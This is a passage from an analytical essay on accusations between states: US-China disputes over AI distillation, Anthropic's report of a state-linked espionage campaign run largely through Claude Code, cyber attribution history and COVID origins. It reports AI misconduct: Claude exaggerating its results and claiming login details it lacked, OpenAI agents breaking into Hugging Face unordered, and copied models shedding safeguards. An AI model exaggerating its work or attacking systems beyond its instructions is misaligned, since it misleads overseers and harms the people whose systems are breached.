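The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had presented the figure as the cost of the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. Much of the confusion came from people who quoted it as the cost of the whole model.

The advisory says only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* made a stronger claim, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by Beijing. Its headline also named China as the accused, while the advisory's title names companies. The article misdated Kratsios's July accusation to June.

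### Beijing's replies

China's commerce ministry first responded on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, 2026), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a spokesperson says the American accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing", and amount to a double standard. The spokesperson cites the short interval between the release of American and Chinese models, and nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The translators read this as a flat rejection of the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models. The wording is a little narrower, because the ministry denies that there is evidence and that Chinese companies *rely* on distillation, and it does not mention false accounts.

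On 9 September, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded to the advisory by asking the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations and smearing China", as quoted in China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026) adds that she had not read the specific reports. She credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) notes that she did not dispute any of the specific claims and that the companies had offered no known rebuttal. She could have pointed out the mistake over GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would have been more damaging than crediting self-reliance.

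On the same day, the commerce ministry argued instead that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and that the United States was politicising a normal technical and commercial issue. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, while offering constructive discussions on AI. The self-reliance argument is awkward to combine with the claim that distillation is common practice, though a company could do most of its own research and still distil.

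In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) wrote in the state-run Global Times that the advisory "provided no evidence". This fairly describes the lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are assertions. However, it ignores the thin evidence Anthropic had published in February, which included the grounds for naming each developer.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington made distillation a priority to align Congress and the executive branch. It notes that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for a body to share information on such threats months before the company allegations. This plausibly explains why the issue rose so fast, but it is not evidence of who opened the accounts.

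### Whether it happened, broke the law or matters for safety

People at Chinese AI companies very probably used American models on a large scale through disguised accounts. Three competitors, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have each reported it, though their reports are not wholly independent because the companies share information. Anthropic also claims to have traced some requests to individual researchers, which would be risky to invent because those researchers could deny it. Some of the answers probably went into training, since there are few other reasons to buy so many on such narrow subjects. Kimi K3 may contain a significant amount of Fable 5's output, but this has not been publicly proven, and the evidence for the claim about the "core" is weaker still.

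Whether the alleged copying was illegal is a separate question, and less settled than the word "theft" implies. The clearest breach is of the providers' terms of service. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had alleged violations of "corporate law", but the company statement it quoted mentions only terms of service and regional restrictions. Several researchers quoted by Shen pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. According to Just Security, whether outputs extracted in bulk count as trade secrets is a novel question, and American computer-fraud law fits better because the buyers used false credentials. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. In 2025, one think-tank expert asked Congress for new powers to criminalise distillation that violates terms of service, which suggests that existing law did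 not clearly do so.

Distillation is lawful and common. Anthropic and the three agencies say so, and American developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Nathan Lambert, who later warned that open models were under threat, objected in May to the phrase "distillation attacks" for this reason. According to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026), *The Distillation Panic* argues that the phrase confuses a standard training method with the abuse of access through false identities and tricks to extract a model's reasoning. If the two were kept separate, Washington could pursue the false accounts without condemning a method American companies use, and Beijing could defend the method without defending the accounts. CyberScoop raised another objection, that American developers trained on other people's writing largely without permission and face lawsuits over it. This weakens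 their moral position more than their legal one, because scraping the open web is different from breaking a company's access rules.

Anthropic argues that distillation is also a safety matter because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous skills spread without them, perhaps to armies and intelligence services. The reasoning is sound, since a developer who trains a model only on another model's answers to coding problems will copy the coding skill but not the refusals. Just Security cites research that supports this. But whether a particular model is dangerous depends on what it can do and what it refuses, and CAISI can measure both without knowing how the model was trained. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, from one of the six accused companies, refused most of the openly malicious requests.

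The safety argument also supports the case for chip export controls. Anthropic writes that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when that progress depends in significant part on American models, and that distillation therefore "reinforce[s] the rationale for export controls". This could be right, but by the same reasoning slow Chinese progress would show that the controls work, and fast progress would show that the United States needs more of them. The argument therefore needs independent evidence of how much distillation contributes, which nobody outside the companies can measure.

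### Anthropic's report on Chinese espionage

The hacking accusation came first, and readers must take more of it on trust. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that it had detected suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September. It assessed "with high confidence" that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The users targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people intervened at a few decision points. The company banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

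Chinese officials denied involvement and said that China opposes hacking. Many security researchers with no sympathy for Beijing also objected to Anthropic's report. Security companies that expose a hacking group normally publish technical traces, such as network addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic published none. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender complained to the BBC that the report made bold claims without evidence others could verify. Some critics suspected that the report was advertising, since a story about Claude's hacking skill also promotes Claude. It did not help Anthropic's credibility that it had first written that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

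One doubt was whether an AI system could carry out that much of an intrusion by itself. This doubt seemed reasonable in 2025, but it is hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human ordering them to. Another doubt was whether Anthropic's account was advertising, which seems less likely because Anthropic also reported that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

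The second doubt, about who was behind the accounts, is as strong as it was. A provider can often see what an attacker asks of its model better than the victim can, but it cannot easily see who employs the attacker. In February 2026 Anthropic at least named the kinds of evidence that led it to three private companies. For the more serious claim that a state sponsored the hackers, it stated "high confidence" but gave no grounds. It may have had good reasons for withholding them, such as protecting victims or a continuing investigation.

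### Chinese accusations against American companies

The nearest Chinese equivalent is the commerce ministry's charge about distillation. In July the ministry said that "as we understand it" many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, and in September it said that some had disclosed doing so. The accusation is weak by the standard Beijing applies to Washington, because the ministry named no company, model or date and gave no numbers. It could have cited the companies' disclosures if they exist.

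The charge is still probably true, but it isn't very damaging. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly permits distillation, so an American start-up that distils it is doing what DeepSeek allows. The example supports Beijing's argument that distillation is normal, but it doesn't address an allegation about 24,000 false accounts.

The industry ministry's warning about Claude Code, which Yuyuan Tantian used in its treatise on the "American disease", is easier to check than anything in the September advisory. The tool runs on the user's own computer, so a developer can watch what it sends and to whom, and one did. The warning has much the same weakness as the distillation cases, because outsiders can see that data leaves the machine but not what Anthropic does with it. Some of the markers may help Anthropic detect the false accounts it complains about.

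Beijing often accuses American agencies of ordinary hacking, but a Chinese developer would find it hard to produce a counterpart to Anthropic's espionage report showing that an American agency had misused its model. When somebody runs GLM-5.2 on their own servers, Z.ai receives no logs. The openness that Chinese officials promote therefore leaves Chinese developers with much less evidence for such accusations.

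### What a checkable accusation would contain

An accuser who wanted outsiders to be able to test the charge would make four claims separately: the accounts belonged together, the company controlled them, the answers they collected went into the company's model, and the government knew. Each claim needs its own evidence and its own level of confidence. The September advisory separates only the last claim, which it calls "likely", and combines the other three. The accuser would also explain how it counted, including how it excluded a reseller's other customers, and give dates that fit the public record.

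The account records contain personal data and details that could help others evade detection, so the public should not expect to see them in full. Outside reviewers could read them under agreed terms, as METR and Redwood read OpenAI's transcripts in August. This time the terms would have to cover the disputed point, and the accused company should have no obvious reason to reject at least one of the reviewers. For a hacking charge, a victim's confirmation or technical traces that other organisations can search for would provide some of the same corroboration.

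Showing that collected answers were used to train a model looks like the hardest step, but it may be testable for open-weight models. The three agencies already advise American companies that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, to make the copies less useful. A provider could instead plant harmless, distinctive patterns in those answers and deposit a sealed description of them with a third party before the suspected model is released. If the released model then reproduced the patterns far more often than chance and ordinary web text would explain, researchers in any country could download it and confirm the result. If it did not, the accuser would have to say so. A negative result would not prove innocence, because the accused developer could have filtered the patterns out. The developer could answer a positive result by showing the same reviewers where its training data came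 from.

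## What blame for cyberattacks shows

Governments have publicly accused one another of hacking for more than a decade, long enough to see how blame affects later talks and the exchange of technical warnings. Some of the same parties now argue about AI. The NSA, CISA and FBI, which issued the distillation advisory of September 2026, earlier accused Chinese hackers of breaking into the networks of American power and water companies. Qihoo 360, Zhou Hongyi's company, helped write the Chinese reply.

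### How governments assign blame and how others contest it

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argued that attribution is a matter of degree, whereas early writers on cyberattacks had treated it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solved or failed to solve. They divided the work into three levels. At the technical level, investigators use log files and malicious code to establish how the intruder got in. At the operational level, they work out what kind of operation it was and who could have run it. For example, Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, needed testing on similar centrifuges, which very few governments could obtain. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why.

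Uncertainty usually grows from the first level to the third. Forensic traces can show how an intruder entered a network, but the motive is a hypothesis that analysts have to test against other evidence. An accuser who correctly identifies the method can therefore still be wrong about the motive.

Rid and Buchanan wanted governments to publish more of their evidence, because detail makes the accuser more credible, lets other experts correct the analysis and helps other potential victims protect themselves. They praised the American indictment of five Chinese army officers in May 2014, which listed the victims, the stolen data and the dates. But it contained less forensic detail than the security company Mandiant had published about the same army unit 15 months earlier.

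In *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, Egloff (2020) studies what happens after a government names a culprit, and is less confident that detail helps. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures, citing similarities to earlier North Korean attacks but no specific data. Many security specialists were unconvinced. In January 2015 the FBI's director added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real internet addresses, and the sceptics disputed that too. Egloff concludes that the extra evidence weakened the accusation by giving critics something to reinterpret. But the FBI had released only a fragment of its evidence, and the United States did not publish a detailed criminal complaint until 2018, so the case is a better argument against partial disclosure than full disclosure.

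An accused state can also spread its own account of an attack. In June 2016 the security company CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence for breaking into the Democratic National Committee's network. The next day Russian military intelligence invented a hacker called "Guccifer 2.0", who claimed to have done it alone. The American government did not formally accuse Russia until 7 October, and rival stories circulated in the meantime.

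After NotPetya, destructive malware that hit Ukraine hardest in 2017, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand blamed Russia's military. Britain's attorney general argued that an assessment becomes more certain as more states take part. This is true only if those states examine the evidence separately. These five share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, so their assessments may not have been independent.

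Governments have reasons to accuse attackers publicly besides persuading doubters. British officials said they wanted to mark the limits of acceptable behaviour and lay the groundwork for penalties. Egloff and Smeets (2023) stress in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* that each decision to go public involves trade-offs. For example, publishing evidence can show the attacker how investigators obtained it.

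These choices distort the public record. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and security companies mostly see attacks on their own customers. Most of those companies are Western and rarely expose Western operations. A count of public accusations is therefore a poor guide to which countries hack the most.

### Volt Typhoon and the Chinese counter-reports

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who have entered American infrastructure networks since about mid-2021. On 24 May 2023, Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments blamed the intrusions on a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft had only "medium confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

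American agencies went further on 7 February 2024, when CISA, the NSA and the FBI published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). They said with "high confidence" that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt physical equipment. They had found intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some at least five years old. Agencies from the other Five Eyes countries co-signed it, although Canada's thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than to American infrastructure.

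The agencies inferred the purpose from the hackers' behaviour. Spies normally take information, but these hackers did little except explore the network and steal fresh passwords. At one organisation they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. At another they had reached one industrial control system and were in a position to reach a second. This is good evidence that they were preparing for sabotage, and the agencies also published technical traces. But the "high confidence" applied to the hackers' purpose, and the agencies' summary stated the link to China's government without arguing for it.

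China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) exploited that gap. In April 2024 it published *Volt Typhoon* (2024) with Qihoo 360's security group and a national laboratory. CVERC reasonably complained that Microsoft and the Five Eyes had given no details of how they connected the hackers to Beijing. It also concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely to be a criminal gang, based on malware samples that Microsoft and the Five Eyes had listed. It found 13 of the 29 samples on VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files. VirusTotal linked the 13 samples to five internet addresses, and the American security company ThreatMon had listed all five in a report on Dark Power, a gang that encrypts victims' files and demands a ransom.

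Shared addresses are weak evidence, and these were especially weak. All five fall in ranges that belonged to Microsoft or to two companies that deliver web content for others, Akamai and Edgecast. Windows computers routinely contact such addresses, so unrelated programs will seem to share them when analysts test the programs on Windows machines. CVERC's own table linked one of the five addresses to every sample CVERC had found.

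ThreatMon had removed the five addresses from its report, which CVERC treated as a cover-up. Global Times' *US company revises evidence after truth about 'Volt Typhoon' revealed by China* (2024) carried the accusation that the American government had ordered the change. CVERC's second report, published the same day (8 July), cited an anonymous source inside ThreatMon. The company's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, called this "entirely false and baseless" in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. He said that ThreatMon had removed the addresses because a later analysis suggested they might be wrong, and that its research did not support a link between Dark Power and Volt Typhoon.

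Trellix, another security company, said the same about CVERC's use of its research. The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* also describes how CVERC misread Mandiant. Mandiant had written that it had "not directly observed" Volt Typhoon break into a particular product. CVERC presented this as contradicting CISA's warning that the group was exploiting it, but Mandiant had only described the limits of what it had seen. Western security companies earn money from the fear of Chinese hackers, as CVERC pointed out, but Trellix and ThreatMon were the best judges of what their own research supported.

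CVERC's explanation also changed between reports. In April it said the motive was money, noting that American agencies had testified about Volt Typhoon days before the president's budget was due. In July it said the motive was to renew Section 702, the law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. According to China Daily, the July report also said there had been over 45 million American cyberattacks on China in nine months, all authorised by Section 702. The law covers collection from American communications companies and does not authorise hacking of foreign networks.

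By October, CVERC had also changed whom it blamed. Its *Volt Typhoon III* (2024) called the affair a "false flag" operation by American intelligence, which it said could imitate criminal gangs. Its main evidence was Marble, a leaked American toolkit that disguises the origin of malicious code and can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. Marble shows that American agencies could mislead investigators, but not that they did so here. It would also have been of little use to these hackers, who worked mainly with stolen passwords and the tools already on their victims' computers and so left little code to disguise. SentinelOne's *China’s Influence Ops* suggests that the intended audiences included opponents of Section 702 and Europeans worried about Chinese spying.

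Chinese officials may have been franker in private. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, the foreign ministry official Wang Lei indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. Neither he nor his colleagues said outright that China was responsible. The report, which Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* also quotes, described the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said most of the Americans present took them as an admission. The account comes from unnamed American sources, so it is only supporting evidence.

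The attribution to China is much stronger than the alternatives CVERC proposed, but years of public blame have not stopped the intrusions. In October, Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that researchers at the telecoms company Lumen had notified hundreds of victims. The hackers route their traffic through chains of hijacked routers and other devices, and can build a new chain in less than two minutes. They relied on this method more heavily after the FBI broke up an earlier network in early 2024.

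Publicity has stopped some operations. Rid and Buchanan describe one that its operators dismantled within an hour of a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky. Two others, Miniduke and Icefog, disappeared after Kaspersky published their technical traces, even though it had named no suspect or country.

### Planted evidence and Chinese accusations

CVERC's general point about false trails is sound, as the Olympic Destroyer malware had shown in 2018. It disrupted the website, Wi-Fi and ticketing of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the opening ceremony on 9 February. Researchers soon found that it resembled North Korean, Chinese and Russian malware. The most convincing resemblance was in a hidden header, a record of the tools used to build the program, which matched one from a North Korean group.

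Kaspersky's researchers showed in March that the header used as evidence against North Korea was a forgery. It listed older tools than the ones that had produced the program, so somebody must have copied it in. Attackers can easily plant the kind of clue that investigators easily find, and this one was exposed only because it contradicted other evidence in the file. The public had no detailed case against anyone else until two and a half years later, in October 2020, when American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

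By 2025 Chinese authorities were making accusations in the American style, naming individuals and offering a reward. A government-affiliated body in Beijing had translated the article by Rid and Buchanan into Chinese. On 15 April police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over attacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February. Chen, Master and Lee reported in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* that the police also accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement. Yuan (2025) wrote in *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks* that the three belonged to the NSA's hacking unit and were also accused of targeting the Chinese company Huawei.

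*Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025) reports that investigators also saw strong indications that the attackers had used AI. Seven months later, Anthropic accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of using Claude. Neither accuser gave outsiders enough evidence to check its claim about who was behind the attacks.

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which maintains the country's standard time. Fortune (2025) reported the ministry's claims that the agency had stolen data from employees' phones in 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, and had later used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's networks. The ministry said it had evidence but did not include any in its post. China's national computer emergency response team did publish a technical analysis, in which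 it likened one of the tools to an NSA tool that had leaked in 2017. The similarity is useful evidence, but other hackers can copy a tool once it has leaked.

In *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, Cui (2025) relayed warnings that an attack could have caused power cuts and failed space launches. The accusations are plausible because the NSA routinely spies on China. But showing that it planned sabotage as well as espionage would require the kind of evidence CISA gave about the Volt Typhoon hackers' behaviour.

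### What blame did to talks

The clearest case of blame damaging cooperation came in 2014. The United States and China had set up a working group on cyber issues the year before. On 19 May the Justice Department announced the charges against the five Chinese army officers. China called the charges fabricated and suspended the group the same day.

But on 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. They also set up a new ministerial dialogue on cybercrime with a hotline, and it first met that December. The indictments had therefore ended a young working group and set cooperation back by about 16 months. In the weeks before Xi's visit, American officials had let it be known that they were preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking, so blame probably gave Washington leverage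 as well. The agreement was also easy for Beijing to accept because it required no confession, only a promise not to do something China had always denied doing.

Whether China kept the promise is disputed. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by 72 groups it believed were based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. The fall had begun in mid-2014, soon after the indictments and more than a year before the agreement. The indictments may have frightened some hackers or their superiors. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the army and his campaign against corruption, which would have made it harder for military hackers to earn money on the side.

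Better concealment might also explain part of the fall, since FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. CrowdStrike, which had different customers, reported attempts against technology and drug companies starting the day after the agreement. By November 2018, a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's terms. The figures show at most that detected break-ins fell sharply and that the agreement did not start the fall. The agreement may have prolonged it for a year or two.

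The promise covered only commercial theft, so Volt Typhoon's intrusions into water and power companies would not break it. Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, urged Trump in May to raise those intrusions with Xi in Beijing. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, argue that the United States still has no credible deterrent against them. This suggests that Washington would find it hard to regain the leverage it had in 2015.

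Accusations do not always stop talks. *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More* (de Guzman, 2026) describes an FBI affidavit of 26 August 2026 that alleged a series of Chinese operations since 2018. The two governments still agreed on the incident channel the following month. In 2014, Beijing chose to suspend the working group in response to charges against serving officers, when it had little to gain from the group.

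### Who hears about a software flaw first

Warnings about software flaws normally go first to whoever maintains the software, so that a fix is ready before attackers learn of them. Three Chinese agencies changed this in China with rules that took effect on 1 September 2021. A company must report a flaw in its own network product to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The rules also forbid anyone to pass an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

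A test came within three months, when an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of programs. The flaw let attackers run their own commands on other people's servers. On 24 November Alibaba's staff reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, and Apache released a fix about two weeks later. In December the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shared threat information, because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly.

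Alibaba had followed normal international practice, and the new rules allowed it to tell Apache. The two-day deadline arguably didn't even apply, because Apache made Log4j and Alibaba only used it. The ministry objected to being left out. The suspension was a mild penalty for such a large company, but other Chinese companies could see that Alibaba had got into trouble at home over a warning that helped the whole world.

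American officials have the opposite worry, that the ministry learns too much. If companies report a flaw to it before a fix exists, Chinese intelligence services could use the flaw before it is fixed. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese groups' use of previously unknown flaws. That conclusion rests largely on the timing of the rise, and the groups may instead have become more skilled. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but American law has no general requirement that companies report flaws in their products to the government within two days.

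The rules show how rivalry can redirect warnings, but they are weaker evidence about blame, because Beijing issued them two years before the Volt Typhoon accusation and no particular accusation explains them. The Alibaba case shows that a government can penalise a company for the order in which it told people about a flaw, even when the warning was accurate and useful. It does not show how many flaws other companies kept to themselves, since unreported flaws leave no record.

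### How far the comparison with AI holds

The distillation dispute closely resembles the older cases because somebody opened the accounts on purpose. The three levels apply to it with little change. They also fit Anthropic's espionage report, which is weakest at the strategic level.

The comparison is weaker when an AI system fails by itself. Analysts could infer Volt Typhoon's purpose from its targets because people had chosen them. OpenAI's agents also chose a target, Hugging Face, and worked hard to break in, but no human had told them to. An investigator using the usual reasoning would correctly infer a capable attacker with a goal, but could then wrongly look for a government behind it.

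Hugging Face could not identify its attacker for several days. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, its investigators might have traced the attack to American servers, and CVERC already has an explanation for attacks from America. Only OpenAI's internal records could have shown that nobody ordered the attack, so Beijing would have had to accept an American company's word that it was an accident.

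The other large difference is who controls the evidence. Volt Typhoon left traces on the systems of hundreds of victims, and Microsoft, Lumen and several governments each saw a different part. CVERC could download the published samples and attempt its own analysis, and others could find the mistakes in that analysis. After an AI failure, most of the evidence is on the developer's servers, so a rival government usually has nothing comparable to download and check.

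An accident is easier for a government to admit to a rival than an attack, provided that the rival believes it was an accident. Admitting to sabotage means admitting to hostility, which is why Wang Lei's reported remarks in Geneva were so indirect. A government whose company lost control of an AI system would be admitting only to carelessness.

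## What the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows

Governments can find carelessness almost as hard to admit as hostility. The usual accusation against China over COVID-19 is that a laboratory accident released the virus, not that anyone released it on purpose. Seven years after the first cases, neither scientists nor governments have settled whether that is true. The main alternative is a zoonotic origin, meaning that the virus, SARS-CoV-2, passed to people from an animal. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people, so a government that admitted causing it would be accepting responsibility for those deaths.

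### How a scientific question became a quarrel between states

Chinese officials restricted information before any foreign government had blamed China. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness. That day, the national health authority told laboratories to publish nothing about the disease without permission and to hand over or destroy their samples. A Shanghai team under Zhang Yongzhen released the first full genome on 11 January through a colleague in Australia, and the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". Other laboratories may have had partial or full sequences since December, according to *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), a report by SAGO, WHO's expert group on the origins of new pathogens.

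The accusations between governments began that spring. On 12 March Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, wrote on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan. He also promoted an article about Fort Detrick, an army research base in Maryland. American soldiers had competed in a military sports event in Wuhan in October 2019, and Fort Detrick had suspended some research that year over safety failings, but nothing connected either fact with the virus. On 30 April President Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him high confidence that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. The office of his intelligence director had said that day that it was still examining whether the outbreak began with infected animals or a laboratory accident. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then said there was "enormous evidence" for a laboratory origin, but he did not publish it.

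Even calling for an inquiry can cost a country export income, as Australia found. Its government called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. China's ambassador replied that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. In May Beijing suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed duties of about 80% on barley. Restrictions on wine, coal, timber and lobsters followed. Beijing gave a technical reason for each measure and had opened the barley investigation in 2018, so the call for an inquiry cannot explain all of the restrictions. But it was on a list of 14 grievances that the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists that November. The barley duties lasted until 2023 and the wine duties until 2024.

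China did support a milder resolution in May 2020 that asked WHO to look for the source of the virus. The resulting study depended heavily on Chinese cooperation, and in March 2021 the joint team of Chinese and international scientists called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The team had little basis for such a firm judgment. It had received verbal assurances about safety from staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses, but had not audited the laboratory. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said when the study came out that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international scientists, later told Danish television that their Chinese colleagues had agreed to mention the hypothesis only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. In July 2021 WHO proposed audits of laboratories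 in Wuhan, and China refused.

### The evidence for each hypothesis

SAGO, which WHO set up later that year, concluded in June 2025 that most of the available scientific evidence supports an animal origin. Earlier coronaviruses also reached people through animals, SARS through civets and possibly raccoon dogs, and MERS through camels. In Wuhan, about a third of the 174 people known to have fallen ill in December 2019 had links to the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals, and many of the others lived nearby. Swabs from the stalls contained genetic traces of several wild species that could have carried the virus. Early genomes of the virus also suggest that it entered the human population twice, which infected animals on sale would explain more easily than one laboratory accident would.

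This case has large gaps. No animal from the market tested positive, and nobody has identified the species that infected people. The closest known relatives of the virus, found in bats in China and Laos, match at most 96.8% of its genome, too little for them to be the direct source. Nearly 45% of the early patients had no known contact with any market, and investigators may have found more cases near Huanan partly because they had better data from there. SAGO accepts that the market spread the virus but cannot say that the outbreak started there.

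The first argument for a research accident is that the outbreak began in the city with China's best-known bat coronavirus laboratory, far from where the closest relatives of the virus live. In 2018 the American non-profit EcoHealth Alliance had proposed a project called DEFUSE with the Wuhan institute and others, which included adding cleavage sites to bat coronaviruses. These sites can help a virus enter human cells. The funder rejected the proposal. SARS-CoV-2 has such a site, unlike its closest known relatives. SAGO replies that similar sites occur naturally in other coronaviruses and that ordinary evolution could have produced this one. An accident could also have happened without engineering, if researchers caught an unmodified virus while collecting or growing samples.

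Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, tries to weigh these facts numerically and finds odds that strongly favour a research-related origin. In such a calculation, the analyst starts with prior odds and multiplies them by how much more likely each observation would be under one hypothesis than the other. For example, if an outbreak in Wuhan were ten times as likely after a research accident as after an animal infection, the location alone would raise the odds of an accident tenfold. The arithmetic is sound, but experts disagree about the inputs, and the analyst can count the same evidence twice if the observations are related. In a $100,000 public debate in 2024, both judges heard probabilistic arguments of this kind and decided for an animal origin.

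SAGO left the laboratory hypothesis open, saying it could not assess it because China had not provided staff health records, safety audits or details of the research. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quotes a complaint that the report "adds almost nothing" to the work of independent investigators, and attributes much of the failure to the missing Chinese data. China's secrecy is weak evidence for a laboratory leak over a wildlife origin, because Beijing has also withheld information about the animals sold in Wuhan and denies that the virus came from Chinese wildlife as firmly as it denies a leak.

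### What governments say now

The American intelligence agencies have never agreed. The table follows the summaries of their public assessments in WHO's report.

| Agency | 2021 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four others | Infected animal, low confidence | Infected animal |
| FBI | Laboratory incident, moderate confidence | Laboratory incident, moderate confidence |
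| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory incident, low confidence |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided |
| One further agency | Undecided | Undecided |

In January 2025 the CIA announced that it now judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. Low confidence means the information is thin or contradictory, so an agency can lean towards one answer and still put little trust in it.

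The CIA's change seems to have involved little new evidence. James Erdman, a CIA officer who reviewed the agencies' work for Trump's intelligence director, testified in May 2026 that CIA leaders had told analysts in November 2024 to choose one hypothesis. In written testimony that Senators Paul and Johnson (2026) sent to the CIA's director, he also alleges that eight of the ten analysts on a CIA team favoured a laboratory leak in late 2022, and that managers changed the conclusion to "we may never precisely know". The CIA strongly rejected the hearing, as Worthy News' *CIA Whistleblower* reported. Erdman's account needs corroboration because his group had orders from a president who had publicly backed the laboratory hypothesis since 2020, and because the CIA had refused to give the group documents. If it is accurate, managers shaped the agency's earlier indecision as much as its later decision.

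In April 2025 both governments published accounts more certain than their evidence justified. The White House's *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19* (2025) argues that the virus has a feature not found in nature and that all human cases came from a single introduction. SAGO disagrees on both points. Later that month China's State Council Information Office issued a white paper in which it declared China's investigation finished, blamed frozen goods from abroad, and called for an investigation in the United States. SAGO found no new evidence in the white paper for the frozen-goods theory and does not consider the work in China finished.

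In June 2026, on her last day as director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard released a set of files titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (ODNI). Anthony Fauci had headed the American infectious-disease institute that funded some coronavirus research in Wuhan. The files were less decisive than their title. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* reports that they refer to a May 2020 assessment by an American national laboratory, which gave equal weight to a laboratory origin and a natural one, and that the intelligence agencies remain divided. The Washington Times (2026) reported that intelligence officials had considered Fauci as an outside reviewer and rejected him. That fits poorly with the claim that he manipulated their assessment, though Erdman says officials followed his advice on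 which experts to consult.

### Lost and withheld evidence

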